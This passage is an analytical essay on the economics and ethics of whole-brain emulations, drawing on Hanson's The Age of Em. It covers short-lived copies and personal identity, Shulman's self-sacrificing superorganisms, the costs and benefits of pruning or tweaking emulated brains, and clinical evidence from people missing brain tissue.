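The post *My attitude towards death* separates two reasons for wanting to avoid death: fearing death and loving life. The trunk's survival might do a lot to calm a spur's fear, but it is less clear that it would help a spur that loves life and wants more of it.

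A spur would never have existed without the agreement to end it, but that alone doesn't justify ending it. Parents who have a child on condition that it dies at twenty don't gain the right to kill it. A somewhat better justification is that in a subsistence economy the hardware would go to another copy, which would enjoy its own hour just as much, so replacing one spur with the next doesn't reduce the total amount of life. This should satisfy people who care only about the total, though the spur being replaced gains nothing from it.

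*Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat* makes the complaint from the spur's point of view. Its author imagines backing up their brain before going rafting on lava. If the raft sinks, the person on it will experience exactly what they would have without a backup, and the author doubts they would feel much consolation. This seems right about the last few seconds. But by the same test, tomorrow has no value to someone about to fall asleep, because whether they wake up makes no difference to what they feel as they drift off. The important question is whether the life that continues is in some sense theirs.

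### Whether the trunk's life counts as the spur's

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that "Relation R", rather than personal identity, is what matters in survival. Shulman quotes its definition as psychological connectedness or continuity with the right cause, which could perhaps be any cause. Two people at different times are connected if direct psychological links join them, such as one remembering the other's experience or carrying out the other's intention. They are continuous if overlapping chains of strong connections join them. You may remember little of being six, but you remember last year, when you remembered the year before, and so on back.

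A thing can be identical only to itself, so two copies in different rooms cannot both be identical to the lawyer who was copied. Relation R, however, can hold between her and both copies, because the trunk and the spur both remember her childhood and set out to do what she intended. Before the copying, she can therefore look forward to the spur's hour much as she looks forward to any other hour, and she loses nothing important when one of her branches ends.

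The spur at minute 59 is in a different position. It shares a past with the trunk, but nobody will remember its hour or carry out a plan it made during it. The trunk is its sibling, not its successor. Relation R connects the two very closely if a chain may run back to the moment of copying and then forward again, but if the chain must run forward in time, nothing links the spur's last minute to the trunk's next one.

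Parfit considered a very similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A teletransporter makes a replica of him on Mars but leaves the original on Earth, with a damaged heart that will stop within days. Parfit rejected the natural view that the man on Earth faces something almost as bad as ordinary death. He also discussed a real sleeping pill that leaves a person awake for an hour, of which they later remember only the first half. People who take such pills don't spend the second half-hour in terror, even though they are on a branch that is about to end and whoever wakes up in the morning will continue from a point before it began.

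Holden Karnofsky takes a similar view in his blog post *What Counts as Death*. If someone made several copies of him, he would care about all of them as he normally cares about his future selves, though he would not strictly be any of them. A spur who feels this way has a good reason to accept an early end, because what it most cares about will carry on in the trunk. This reason weakens as the two diverge. After an hour they still share practically everything, but after ten years the copy might have married and changed its religion, and the trunk's survival would be little comfort.

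Shulman points out that even a selfish emulation, if she cares equally about the two copies she is about to make, would want them to care equally about each other. Otherwise each may waste effort on getting the better of the other. She therefore has a reason to train herself out of caring only about her own branch before she copies herself.

### What philosophers say about the teletransporter

Shulman also cites a survey on Parfit's simpler case, in which a machine destroys the traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 36 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent the view that the traveller dies. When the organisers asked again in 2020, about 35 per cent chose survival and 40 per cent death.

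These numbers are limited evidence about spurs. The traveller loses no memories and has exactly one successor, and as Shulman points out, the question doesn't ask about copies who share an ancestor. A philosopher could think that the traveller survives and still think that a spur dies. Someone who thinks that the teletransporter kills might happily agree to become a spur's trunk, reasoning that the spur will be a different person, but the spur would hold the same view and have only an hour to live.

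A forecast of whether employers will use spurs doesn't depend on what most philosophers think about ending them. An employer needs only a few good lawyers whose copies will work for an hour and then end without a struggle, and can find them by trial. How the copies behave as the hour runs out is better evidence for the forecast than survey answers. Their behavior doesn't settle whether ending them is wrong, because a spur that ends cheerfully may be right about what it is losing, or may be a copy of somebody with an unusual opinion.

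### Groups that end willingly

In 2010 Shulman argued that competition would favour what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. His argument doesn't depend on their reasons. Some might hold Parfit's view of survival. Others might think that each copy really dies, but accept this as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for a country, even a hundred million times over, as long as another copy can continue their projects.

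Willing members raise output because the group can reuse hardware the moment a copy stops being worth running. Copies who care mainly about their own survival would rather escape, so an employer has to guard them, bargain with them or let them live. The difference is greatest in experiments. Shulman imagines altering the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the subject impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. A group that can delete its failures can try far more of them than a group that has to look after every one. (It is not a pleasant research programme, and the willingness of the volunteers doesn't make it much more so.)

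Resetting also keeps a group's values stable. The group saves one member's state and tests copies of it thoroughly, with psychological examinations, staged temptations and direct inspection of the software. Once satisfied, it makes as many copies as it needs. New experiences might gradually change what a copy cares about, so for as long as the work continues, the group replaces each copy after a limited time with a fresh one made from the tested state.

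Shulman thinks copying an emulation and resetting the copies to a saved state would be most useful where trust is low. A government could staff its police or army with copies of one tested official. Two countries that distrust each other could send joint teams to inspect weapons sites, then return the inspectors to their saved states so that neither side takes military secrets home. The same method could protect a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship, since it preserves whatever values the saved official had.

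Such groups might dominate the market because wages are so close to costs. If an hour of fully rested work sells for 1.2 units, a group that uses one-hour spurs makes a profit and can pay for more copies, while a worker who keeps running costs nearly twice that price and can't pay for her own hardware. A country could ban the practice, but in a world where economies double within weeks, its neighbours would soon be far richer. Shulman adds an alarming military example. If a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill nine-tenths of the attackers, ordinary people would be horrified. A superorganism could regard those deaths as routine deletion on a larger scale.

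### Contracts as a cheaper way to cooperate

Hanson replied to Shulman in a 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that sharing values makes cooperation easier but thought Shulman had underestimated the drawbacks.

One drawback of going back repeatedly to one saved mind is lost innovation, because the group discards whatever its copies learned while adapting to different jobs. There may be no easy way to merge those lessons into one mind, and the copy that is best on average across a hundred tasks may be much worse at each of them than a specialist. A police force whose copies were replaced every week would also lose experience. Last year's cases could not corrupt its officers, but they would know about those cases only from the files.

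Hanson also doubts that loyalty would be easy to achieve. He thinks Shulman assumes that a mind's values are like a small file, which is no harder to keep the same in every part of a large system than to let vary. But values may be hard to separate from everything else a mind has learned. Parts of a system that adapt to different circumstances may come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Nature and business both seem to support this, since values are more unified within one brain than within a species, and within a firm than within a nation. Evolution and culture have also long been adapting people to loyal teams, so making them much more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

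In Hanson's view, most of the gains that Shulman describes don't require shared values, because property rights, contracts and trade would produce them too. Farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and this didn't require them to be devoted to a superorganism. Unlike a farmer, an em can agree to the terms of its life before it exists, including what it starts with and that it will end when it can no longer pay. Ems would need property rights in any case to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules among copies of one person should cost little extra.

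Hanson's argument seems stronger for ordinary work. The thousand spurs reading contracts need to accept their ending, or at least be unable to prevent it, but they don't need a common cause. Nor does resetting require one, since any employer with a saved state and a suitable contract can do it. Shulman's argument is stronger for police, soldiers and inspectors, because contracts depend on the people who enforce them. Hanson accepts that many workers would be copies of the same intensively trained em and would therefore cooperate a bit better, but he sees no reason for this to spread to a whole civilisation.

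Another drawback of the contracts is that a spur may no longer want to end when its hour is up, whereas a member of a superorganism still would. The trunk consented before the copying, when both branches were still in its future, but the spur must keep the agreement knowing that it is the branch that ends. An employer could offer every spur a last-minute choice between erasure and storage, which would cost little if few chose storage. If nearly all chose storage, that would suggest that consent given before copying is a poor guide to what spurs want at the end.

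### Who gets copied

A few people who are calm about ending can fill an economy with their copies without anyone changing their mind about death, just as a few people willing to work for low wages can. In 1994 Hanson expected lineages that compared ending a copy to forgetting a party to outgrow those that thought of it as a death. In his 2016 book, most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, who are about as unusual as today's billionaires and Olympic gold medallists. Willingness to end would be another requirement for joining that group, along with talent and a taste for work.

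How much selection for willingness to end narrows the population depends partly on whether emulations cooperate through contracts or as superorganisms. Hanson thinks that peacefully accepting a contract takes much less selection than loyal devotion to a group, so an economy run on contracts could include people who love their own lives, provided they keep their word. A market full of superorganisms would have less room for them. A larger worry than the spur itself is that selection over many generations of copying could affect much more than attitudes to death.

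Since a spur is a complete copy, it is conscious if its trunk is, and the operator's plans for minute 60 don't affect what it experiences at minute 30. A spur that lasts an hour misses whatever takes longer, such as finding out whether a contract held up in court or slowly changing its mind about a friend. The trunk can still do these things, but trunks live only a small share of the hours lived in such an economy. Hanson's plumber, for instance, will remember only about 1 per cent of the hours that he and his copies live each day.

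## Choosing which faculties to remove

The spur that checks agreement 412 needs to read, remember a good deal of contract law and guess what the other party intends. It won't need its sense of balance, its ear for music or its wish for children during its hour of work. An employer who could remove some of these unneeded faculties would undercut everyone who couldn't.

### Cutting, shrinking, replacing and turning down

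The crudest way to save money is to delete a brain region. The operator removes the region's cells from the model, along with every connection into and out of it, and no longer has to store or compute them. But neighbouring regions then stop receiving its signals. If the deleted region had been inhibiting one of them, that neighbour may become overactive. An operator could reduce the disruption by feeding the neighbours the average signal that the region used to send, which takes almost no computation.

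Shrinking a region, by modeling it with fewer cells or in less detail, is gentler than removing it. Hanson thinks ems may expand some brain regions and reduce others. A lawyer with a smaller auditory region might still follow a phone call but get less out of a string quartet. Choosing which cells to remove is difficult because a memory usually depends on connections scattered across many of them.

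Ordinary software could replace some faculties. When the lawyer multiplies 37 by 48 in her head, she occupies a whole simulated brain for perhaps half a minute, while a processor needs about a billionth of a second. To replace this faculty, engineers would have to recognise from her neurons that she wants to multiply, read out the two numbers, and write the answer back in a form the rest of her brain can use. That is much harder than arithmetic, so most employers would just give her a virtual calculator. Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* lists reasons people give for expecting written software to beat software that resembles a brain, including more reliable memory and easier modification. These advantages also make replacement attractive, but an employer who could replace enough of the lawyer's faculties might not need her at all.

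The last option, a tweak, frees no hardware, so it is worthwhile only if the worker gets more done. It is also the easiest change to undo.

### Finding out what a job needs

An operator removing faculties from an emulated lawyer would start with a working mind but no list of its parts. Hanson told John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that this is possible because engineers can emulate a brain without understanding its higher levels. The operator would, however, have access to every operation in her brain, which brain emulation researcher Randal Koene (2011) thinks would allow gradual and tentative changes.

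The simplest way to search is to make one change at a time. The operator saves the lawyer's rested state, makes a copy, alters it and has it check agreements whose faults are already known. Unaltered copies check the same agreements for comparison. If the altered copy does more work for its cost, it becomes the starting point for the next change. Otherwise the operator deletes it and goes back to the saved state.

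If Shulman is right that alterations usually do harm, most of the altered copies would end up impaired. Some parts of the brain that look irrelevant to legal work, such as those that control hormones and alertness, affect how the whole brain runs. If emulations are conscious, each failed trial gives a person a brain injury, even if that person exists for only an hour.

The trials take many hours of work, which a large family of copies can divide among its members. Suppose the lawyer's output varies by 20 per cent from hour to hour, and a change lowers it by 1 per cent. To have a four-in-five chance of noticing, the operator needs about 6,300 hours of work with the change and as many without it. Testing a thousand changes against one unaltered group takes about 6.3 million hours, or a little over six hours per copy in a family with a million copies at work. The figure should be lower if every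 copy starts from the same state and works on the same agreements, since moods and materials cause much of the variation.

Backups in the brain could mislead the search. If the left and right sides of a region can each do the same job alone, the operator can remove either one without harm and might conclude that both are useless, but a copy that lacks both will fail. The operator therefore can't predict the effect of combined cuts from the results of single cuts, and has to test again after every cut. A thousand regions make 499,500 pairs, and testing every pair would take more than three billion hours.

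Rare faults need long tests too. If 30,000 hours pass without a particular blunder, the operator can be about 95 per cent sure that it happens less than once in 10,000 hours. Copies can split those hours, but at least one copy has to live through months of subjective time to reveal a fault that builds up slowly, such as a mania that takes months to develop. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective year takes less than nine hours, though the operator still pays to run the whole year. Spurs largely avoid this problem because they end before a slow fault can appear.

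Alexander expects such research to advance quickly. On Slate Star Codex, he points out that brain science is slow today partly because it is hard to open someone's skull and change things without killing them. With emulations, researchers could run randomised trials on thousands of copies of one subject and reload any that died.

They would also have a strong motive. In a comment under Hanson's post *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reader imagines a version of an em that does the same work with 10 per cent less processing. If its copies pay 5 per cent of their wages to the researchers, they are still cheaper than their rivals and can take over a whole industry. Collecting the fee might be difficult. Shulman thinks the temptation to pirate improved emulations would be greater than the temptation to pirate software is now, because emulated labour would be a far larger share of business costs than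 any program is. A superorganism would have less trouble, since its members could limit their own numbers to keep the price up.

Shulman worries more about the risks that the winners of this race would accept. If a change raises productivity but also makes insanity or altered values more likely, a cautious lineage that rejects it may lose its market before the harm appears in its competitors' copies.

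### Why a brain might have parts to spare

Hanson expects many cuts to succeed because he thinks evolution often builds flexible systems out of far more parts than any one task requires. For example, a single-celled organism uses considerable resources to make many more enzymes than it needs in its present surroundings. The extra enzymes let it survive in other surroundings, and they let a mutation alter one chemical pathway while another keeps doing the same job.

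Hanson illustrates this with a toy circuit that has four input lines, four output lines and sixteen logic gates, each of which combines two signals into one. The choice of gates and wires represents an organism's genes, and the outputs for each set of inputs represent its behaviour. Hanson writes that four gates would be enough, but a four-gate circuit evolves badly because it has so few alternative wirings that almost any random change breaks it. With sixteen gates, many different wirings behave identically, so the circuit can drift from one to another while still working, until it is one change away from doing something new.

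Hanson overstates what four gates can do when he writes that they can produce every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. There are 2⁶⁴ such mappings, and four two-input gates allow at most 2⁵² circuits, so they cover fewer than one mapping in 4,000. His illustration still works for those mappings.

Hanson suggests that human brains may resemble the sixteen-gate circuit, in that they hold a very large set of mental tools that can connect in many ways. As people learn a task they activate a smaller volume of brain, as one would expect if learning means finding a short path between the right tools. People can also keep many abilities after losing a lot of brain tissue. Hanson concludes that an operator could discard many of the modules that a job doesn't use, and that for many tasks the cuts might reach 50 to 90 per cent before performance suffered too much.

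If output held steady, cuts on that scale would let the same hardware do between two and ten times as much work. Spurs save a factor of two or three, and the two savings would multiply.

The estimate relies on an analogy to evolved circuits, which can be larger than necessary without having any spare parts. A circuit that evolved with sixteen gates may be using all of them. Somebody who knows what it does can design a four-gate replacement, but removing twelve gates from the original will probably break it. Similarly, a brain could contain four times the machinery that a lawyer's work requires and still have no region that engineers could delete. They would have to redesign the lawyer's brain to get the saving, and Hanson's scenario assumes that they can't.

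A cell's extra enzymes for foods it never encounters are a better model for pruning. They correspond to faculties for tasks outside the job, such as finding the way home or throwing a ball, which an operator could remove without redesigning anything. Hanson also notes that evolution doesn't always produce spare parts. A skeleton has no extra bones for new uses, because the demands on it have been predictable. Brain systems that do an old and unchanging job might have equally little slack.

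Pruning could also remove the flexibility that the spare parts provide. This would matter little for a spur, which does one familiar task and ends. A trunk that has to learn new law every year would be a poor candidate. The obvious arrangement is to leave the trunk whole and prune a copy before multiplying it, although the operator then has to repeat the pruning for each new version of the trunk.

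Robin Hanson suggests cutting 90 per cent of a brain, but he also predicts in *The Age of Em* that ems are unlikely to lose any large human capacity. These claims are compatible if the brain can do most things in several ways. An operator might then remove many modules and leave every capacity in place, though weaker or clumsier.

### When a cut pays

Whether a cut is worth making depends on how much hardware it frees and how much it reduces output. Let *k* be the share of the original hardware that the pruned emulation still needs, and *q* the share of the original output that it still produces. Each unit of output then costs *k*/*q* times what it did before. If an emulation needs half the hardware and does 80 per cent of the work, each unit of output costs 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as much, a saving of more than a third. The employer can make up the missing output by running the pruned copy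 1.25 times as fast, or by replacing every four unpruned copies with five pruned ones.

A competitive employer would keep removing faculties well after performance began to fall. The table uses invented figures for a job in which output drops slowly at first and then collapses.

| Hardware left (*k*) | Output left (*q*) | Cost per unit of output (*k*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
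| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.00 |

The cheapest worker here produces 40 per cent less than it did before. Anyone who met it would probably think it slow, but its employer would have no reason to mind.

Costs that don't shrink with the brain make pruning less attractive. Each worker may need a manager's attention, a licence for legal databases and somebody to check the results. If these come to *f* times the original hardware cost, the cost per unit of output changes from 1 + *f* to (*k* + *f*)/*q*. For the emulation with half the hardware (*k* = 0.5) and 80 per cent of the output (*q* = 0.8), the saving disappears once *f* reaches 1.5. Pruning would therefore suit workers who need little supervision, though it might well increase the supervision they need.

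The formula also assumes that an employer can add up the output of separate workers. This is reasonable for sorting documents, where five mediocre workers can replace four good ones, but not when each piece of work has to reach a minimum standard. If a proof or an operation requires more than the pruned emulation can manage, *q* is zero and adding copies doesn't help.

A small loss of accuracy at each step can become a large one over a long task. Suppose the full emulation gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the pruned one 97 per cent, and a single mistake spoils the result. Over ten steps, the full emulation succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the pruned one 74 per cent. If the pruned emulation needs half the hardware, it costs 0.61 times as much per success. Over fifty steps, the success rates fall to 61 and 22 per cent, and the pruned emulation costs 1.39 times as much. The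 two cost about the same per success at 34 steps. These figures understate the cost of pruning because they assume that someone notices every failure at no cost. A missed clause in a contract, for example, might go unnoticed until the parties are in court.

### Neurons or synapses

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, looks easy to remove from an emulated office worker. Its best-known function is coordinating movement, and an emulation at a virtual desk could move its virtual hands by simpler means. In an email debate in *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), Rafal Smigrodzki pointed out that brain implants with a few hundred electrodes can already move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord, and he took this as evidence that the brain is highly modular. Hanson replied that one such case did not show the brain to be any more modular than most software. That reply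 is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his hope of discarding most of a brain's modules.

The savings from removing the cerebellum depend on whether an emulation's cost scales with the number of neurons or the number of synapses, the connections between them. By the usual count, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with some 69 billion in the cerebellum and only 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. But most cerebellar neurons are tiny granule cells with around four inputs each. Most of the cerebellum's synapses are on about 15 million much larger Purkinje cells, which may have 200,000 inputs each. That gives the cerebellum roughly 3 trillion synapses, compared with roughly 150 trillion in the cortex.

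| Region | Neurons | Share of the brain's neurons | Synapses, roughly | Share of the two regions' synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 3 trillion | 2% |
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 19% | 150 trillion | 98% |

Deleting the cerebellum reduces *k* to about 0.2 if cost is proportional to the number of neurons, but only to about 0.98 if it is proportional to the number of synapses. Suppose the lawyer also loses a tenth of her output, which is plausible because the cerebellum seems to contribute to language and planning as well as movement. Her cost per unit of work then falls to 0.22 in the first case and rises to 1.09 in the second, so the deletion saves money only in the first.

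Synapse counts are the better guide to cost on present evidence, since the 2026 memo attributed most of the hardware cost to storing synapse data. Modelling the chemistry inside every cell would shift some of the cost back towards neurons, but probably not enough to make the cerebellum the most expensive part. To halve the cost of an emulation, an operator would have to remove much of the cortex.

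Cortical areas are harder to do without. In notes of a conversation published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson suggested that a single mental task may involve many different modules, to explain why improving one module does little for the whole system. For pruning, this means that each job may use more of the brain than you would expect from its description. Reading a contract draws on vision, language, memory and some sense of what people want, and it's hard to identify a part of the cortex that contributes to none of these.

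An employer also has to be able to reuse the hardware that a cut frees. Derek Shiller, a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, uses "enbrainment" for the degree to which an algorithm's main parts run on hardware dedicated to them. Human brains are highly enbrained, because different circuits serve different functions, while programs on ordinary computers are not. In an ordinary data centre, memory that used to hold the lawyer's cerebellum can hold part of another emulation. But *The Age of Em* includes a variation in which a family of copies runs on hardware designed for its own brain. Deleting a region could then leave part of the chip idle until the manufacturer redesigned it.

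### Workers who think of nothing else

Alexander thinks employers could strip emulations of much of their humanity without deleting anything. Many of the changes would work like psychiatric drugs, except that an operator could apply them to one small brain region and switch them off at will. An emulation has no liver or heart for them to damage, and if its mind went wrong, the operator could reload a backup.

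Sexual desire would be an early target. Sex takes time and attention, and ems don't need it to reproduce, so Hanson suggests that they may suppress the desire with tweaks that resemble castration, perhaps using a switch they control. He still expects demand for sex and romance to persist. Alexander, a psychiatrist, replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire, and he expects an equivalent for ems within minutes of the em era starting.

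Alexander then considers stimulants such as Adderall, which help people concentrate but can be addictive and bad for the body. Many of their unwanted mental effects come from brain areas unrelated to focus. A tweak to an em's brain could leave those areas alone, so employers would have little reason not to keep every worker on a permanent dose. Alexander mentions a Zack Davis song about an em who drafts contracts and begins to wonder about philosophy on the job, and says an employer with this technology would turn up the dose rather than dismiss the worker.

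Alexander worries most about control of the brain's reward centres. Surgeons can already stimulate these areas directly, which is called wireheading when it is done for pleasure. In an emulation it would take a line of code. An em who controlled its own reward centre would have no further use for leisure, while an employer who controlled it could make work the only thing that felt good. Hanson expects little slavery among ems, because there is hardly any profit in owning a worker who would accept subsistence wages anyway. Alexander answers that being a slave is nowhere near as bad as having somebody else control your reward centre. Combining this control with the stimulant would produce a worker who thinks only about the task and doesn't want to think about anything else.

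All of these tweaks leave *k* at 1 and try to raise *q*. Hanson's post *How Human Are Meditators?* quotes the writer Sam Harris on a study in which people reported being lost in thought 46.9 per cent of the time. If all of that time were wasted and a tweak recovered it, output would rise by a factor of nearly 1.9, about the same gain as halving the hardware without hurting the work. The true gain would surely be smaller, because the figure covers life in general rather than working hours, and people often daydream when their task needs little attention.

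### What breaks, daydreams and friends are for

Hanson replies that Alexander has too little respect for how human minds work. He argues that our habits and brain modules exist because they once helped our ancestors compete, so an employer would do better to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. His example is Alexander himself, who has a demanding full-time job and still writes long, careful essays. Hanson doubts that a drug to make Alexander forget sex and stop daydreaming would make him more productive overall, and thinks employers in an em economy would want many copies of him much as he is.

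Hanson gives rest breaks as an example. He says they reliably raise productivity, and that the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated the worker is. A 1997 study by Robert Henning and colleagues, which Shulman cites, found less consistent results when it added frequent short breaks to the day of computer operators at two workplaces. Productivity rose at the smaller workplace when the breaks included stretching exercises, but it didn't rise at the larger one. If the gain comes from relieving sore eyes and stiff legs, an emulation with a comfortable virtual body wouldn't get it. Mental fatigue would remain, but a spur that works for one hour can end before it needs a break. Hanson's point about breaks therefore applies more to the trunk than to the spurs who do most of the work.

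His case for mind-wandering is better. Someone absorbed in a task can miss a problem just outside it, which a drifting mind sometimes finds. The lawyer's spur might be halfway through a payment schedule when it remembers that the company on page one went bankrupt last year. Experiments on whether mind-wandering helps creativity have given conflicting results, so nobody knows how often this happens. The insight would also be useful only if it came within the spur's hour and the spur wrote it down.

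The brain areas involved in daydreaming also have many other functions. They belong to the default mode network, which becomes active within a fraction of a second after a person finishes a task. Scientific American describes an experiment in which meditators focused on their breathing and pressed a button whenever they noticed their attention had drifted. Activity in the network rose during the drifting. Other studies link the network to remembering one's own life, working out what other people think, making moral judgements and imagining the future.

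Hanson considers this network a plausible candidate for reduction. He thinks human brains grew large partly to track how others saw us and to prepare defences against their accusations, and an emulation with less need to manage its image could spend less effort on this. But a lawyer without the network might no longer be able to imagine how an angry supplier would read a contract clause in three years' time. Deleting it would suit jobs that involve no people and little planning, and few such jobs may be left for emulations.

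Turning the network down is different, since meditators do so deliberately. Harris reports that experienced meditators have less activity in it, find painful stimuli less unpleasant and are less anxious while they wait for them. People who fear that competition will cut away the network tend to call the result an empty shell, while others regard quieting it as one of the highest human callings. Hanson says it can't be both, but it may be if the result depends on how much the network is quieted and for how long. A meditator who quiets it for an hour can still use it afterwards to remember a friend's birthday, which a permanently altered worker could not. An employer would gain attention from the quieting but save no hardware, because a brain uses slightly more energy on a focused task than at rest.

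Hanson also argues that workers who attend only to the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and handle office politics, and that love and sex can help maintain those relationships. He predicts that ems will tend to be married, because married people are more productive. However, productive people may simply be more likely to marry. Office politics also affects who gets promoted, and a worker who gets ahead by flattering the boss gains at the expense of colleagues, while the firm may gain nothing. An employer choosing which mind to copy a million times would prefer the skills that make a team work well to those that help one member get ahead, so trust and friendship would probably survive that choice better than scheming.

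Hanson claims only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive ones early in the em era, and he offers no assurance about the long term. His claim still allows a mixed arrangement in which the trunk keeps its daydreams, marriage and evenings off while its spurs are tweaked to focus strongly. An employer could test this by having a thousand tweaked spurs and a thousand untweaked ones review the same agreements, then counting the faults each group finds.

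Some employers might not need to alter anyone. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a critical review of *The Age of Em* for Econlib (2016), argues that they would simply copy the most "robot-like" humans. Among billions of people, some rarely daydream at work, have little interest in sex and would happily read contracts all day. A copy of such a person would have a whole brain, with no need for trials and no risk of a botched operation.

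## What people with missing brain tissue can still do

Hanson estimates, partly from medical evidence, that an operator could discard 50 to 90 per cent of a brain before its work suffered. He suggests on Overcoming Bias that losing half a brain might not greatly reduce performance. Relevant evidence comes from neurologists' tests of people who lost large parts of their brains to epilepsy surgery or strokes, or were born without them.

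An employer would accept much worse results than a doctor would. A patient who lost 40 per cent of her ability to work would count as badly disabled, but halving an emulated lawyer's hardware would still be profitable if she lost the same share of her ability.

### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons treat some severe childhood epilepsies by removing one hemisphere of the brain (a hemispherectomy), or by leaving it in place with its blood supply and cutting its connections to the rest of the brain (a hemispherotomy). After either operation, the child grows up thinking with about half a cortex. Patients usually have a weak arm and leg on the side opposite the lost hemisphere and can't see one half of the visual field. Neither impairment would hinder an emulation much, since a virtual desk can have every document on the side she sees.

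Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, scanned six adults aged 20 to 31 who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and eleven years. They divided the remaining cortex into 200 patches and measured how closely activity in each patch rose and fell with activity in the others at rest. They compared the results with those of six matched volunteers and 1,482 other healthy people. In healthy brains, the patches form seven networks, and the patches within each network tend to be active together. The patients had the same seven networks, and the links within each network were about as strong as usual. The links between different networks were much stronger than usual, above the 95th percentile of the large sample in four of the six patients.

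The six patients studied by Kliemann and colleagues averaged 105 for verbal comprehension and 85 for perceptual organisation, on scales where the population average is 100. All six scored higher on the verbal scale, by 6 to 32 points. An emulated lawyer with those verbal scores would be good value at half the usual running cost. But the study selected high-functioning patients, so their scores may not be typical.

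Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied a less selected group. They invited everyone who had had a hemispherotomy at their hospital in Bonn between 1992 and 2015. They reported IQ scores for 22 of the 26 people they analysed. The median was 77, and about 94 per cent of the population score higher than that. Eight of the 22 scored below 70, the usual threshold for intellectual disability, and only two scored above 90.

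Disease and seizures before surgery probably lowered these scores more than the surgery itself did. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a paper about people born with only one working hemisphere, cites a study by Pulsifer and colleagues of 71 children who had hemispherectomies at an average age of 7.2. Their cognitive performance changed little after the operation. The remaining hemisphere may not be healthy either. *Morphometrics of the preserved post-surgical hemisphere in pediatric drug-resistant epilepsy* compared healthy controls with 32 people who had had epilepsy surgery in childhood, though not all of them had lost a hemisphere. The patients had less white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, in the hemisphere that surgeons had not operated on. Half of a healthy brain might therefore do better than an IQ of 77 suggests, at least if it had as long to adapt as these patients' brains did.

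Word and face recognition are a good test of adaptation, because the left hemisphere usually contributes more to recognizing words and the right to recognizing faces. Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested 40 people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. According to IFLScience's *People missing half their brain still recognize words and faces*, each person saw a face or a four-letter word for three-quarters of a second, then another for 150 milliseconds, and had to decide whether the two were the same. The patients did slightly worse than the control group but averaged over 80 per cent on both words and faces. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so somebody who knew the answer three times in five and guessed the rest would score 80. An error rate of nearly 20 per cent would be too high for legal work, but a lawyer would have longer than 150 milliseconds to read each word.

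### An accountant without a cerebellum

A few people are born without a cerebellum, where most of the brain's neurons are. Yu and colleagues (2015) described a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with dizziness and turned out to have no cerebellum. She had not spoken clearly until she was six or walked until she was seven. As an adult she was still unsteady on her feet and slurred her speech slightly, but she was married and had a daughter.

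More sensitive tests reveal more deficits. *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception* (2018) reports on a 26-year-old woman with the same condition, perhaps the same patient. In one test, eyeblink conditioning, a signal such as a tone comes just before a puff of air to the eye. Most people soon learn to blink at the signal, but she did not. She was also poor at judging time.

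Another case involves work more like what emulations would do. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* describes a 55-year-old accountant who saw doctors about back pain. They discovered by accident that she had no cerebellum. Doctors had diagnosed her with cerebral palsy when she was two because she moved poorly and was slow to develop. Evidently a person can do skilled desk work without a cerebellum if she has never had one. Deleting an emulation's cerebellum would probably save an employer little, because it has so few of the brain's synapses.

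### The civil servant with hydrocephalus

In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up inside the brain and presses the tissue outwards against the skull. In 2007 Lionel Feuillet, a neurologist in Marseille, and his colleagues reported on a 44-year-old man who had come to hospital with mild weakness in his left leg. Doctors had put a drainage tube in his head when he was a baby and taken it out when he was 14. Scans showed a huge pocket of fluid with a thin layer of brain around it. The man had an IQ of 75, worked as a civil servant, and was married with two children.

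This man may have lost a smaller share of his brain cells than of his brain volume, so his case doesn't prove that most of a brain is unnecessary, although people often cite it as proof. Feuillet told New Scientist that the reduction in volume looked like more than 50 to 75 per cent, but his team had judged this by eye rather than measuring it. In a comment reproduced in *“Is Your Brain Really Necessary?”, Revisited* (2015), Rex Jung, a neuropsychologist who has seen many patients with hydrocephalus, stresses that their grey and white matter is partly preserved, though squashed. An emulation's cost depends on how many connections the computer has to store, so squashing the same connections into half the space would save nothing.

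Jung adds that when damage comes on slowly, the brain often adapts and few problems are obvious, but detailed testing reveals others. He is also confident that such patients' "normal" intelligence is well below what it was before the illness. Nobody knows what Feuillet's patient would have scored with an undamaged brain, so the case doesn't provide the comparison an employer would want when deciding whether to prune a lawyer.

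### Why an adult emulation would do worse

The children in these studies lost brain tissue before they had done most of their learning. Kliemann's six adults used the half they kept to learn nearly everything they know about their work. The emulated lawyer learned contract law with a whole brain, so if an operator deletes half of that brain, she loses whatever she had stored there, along with any skill that needed both halves.

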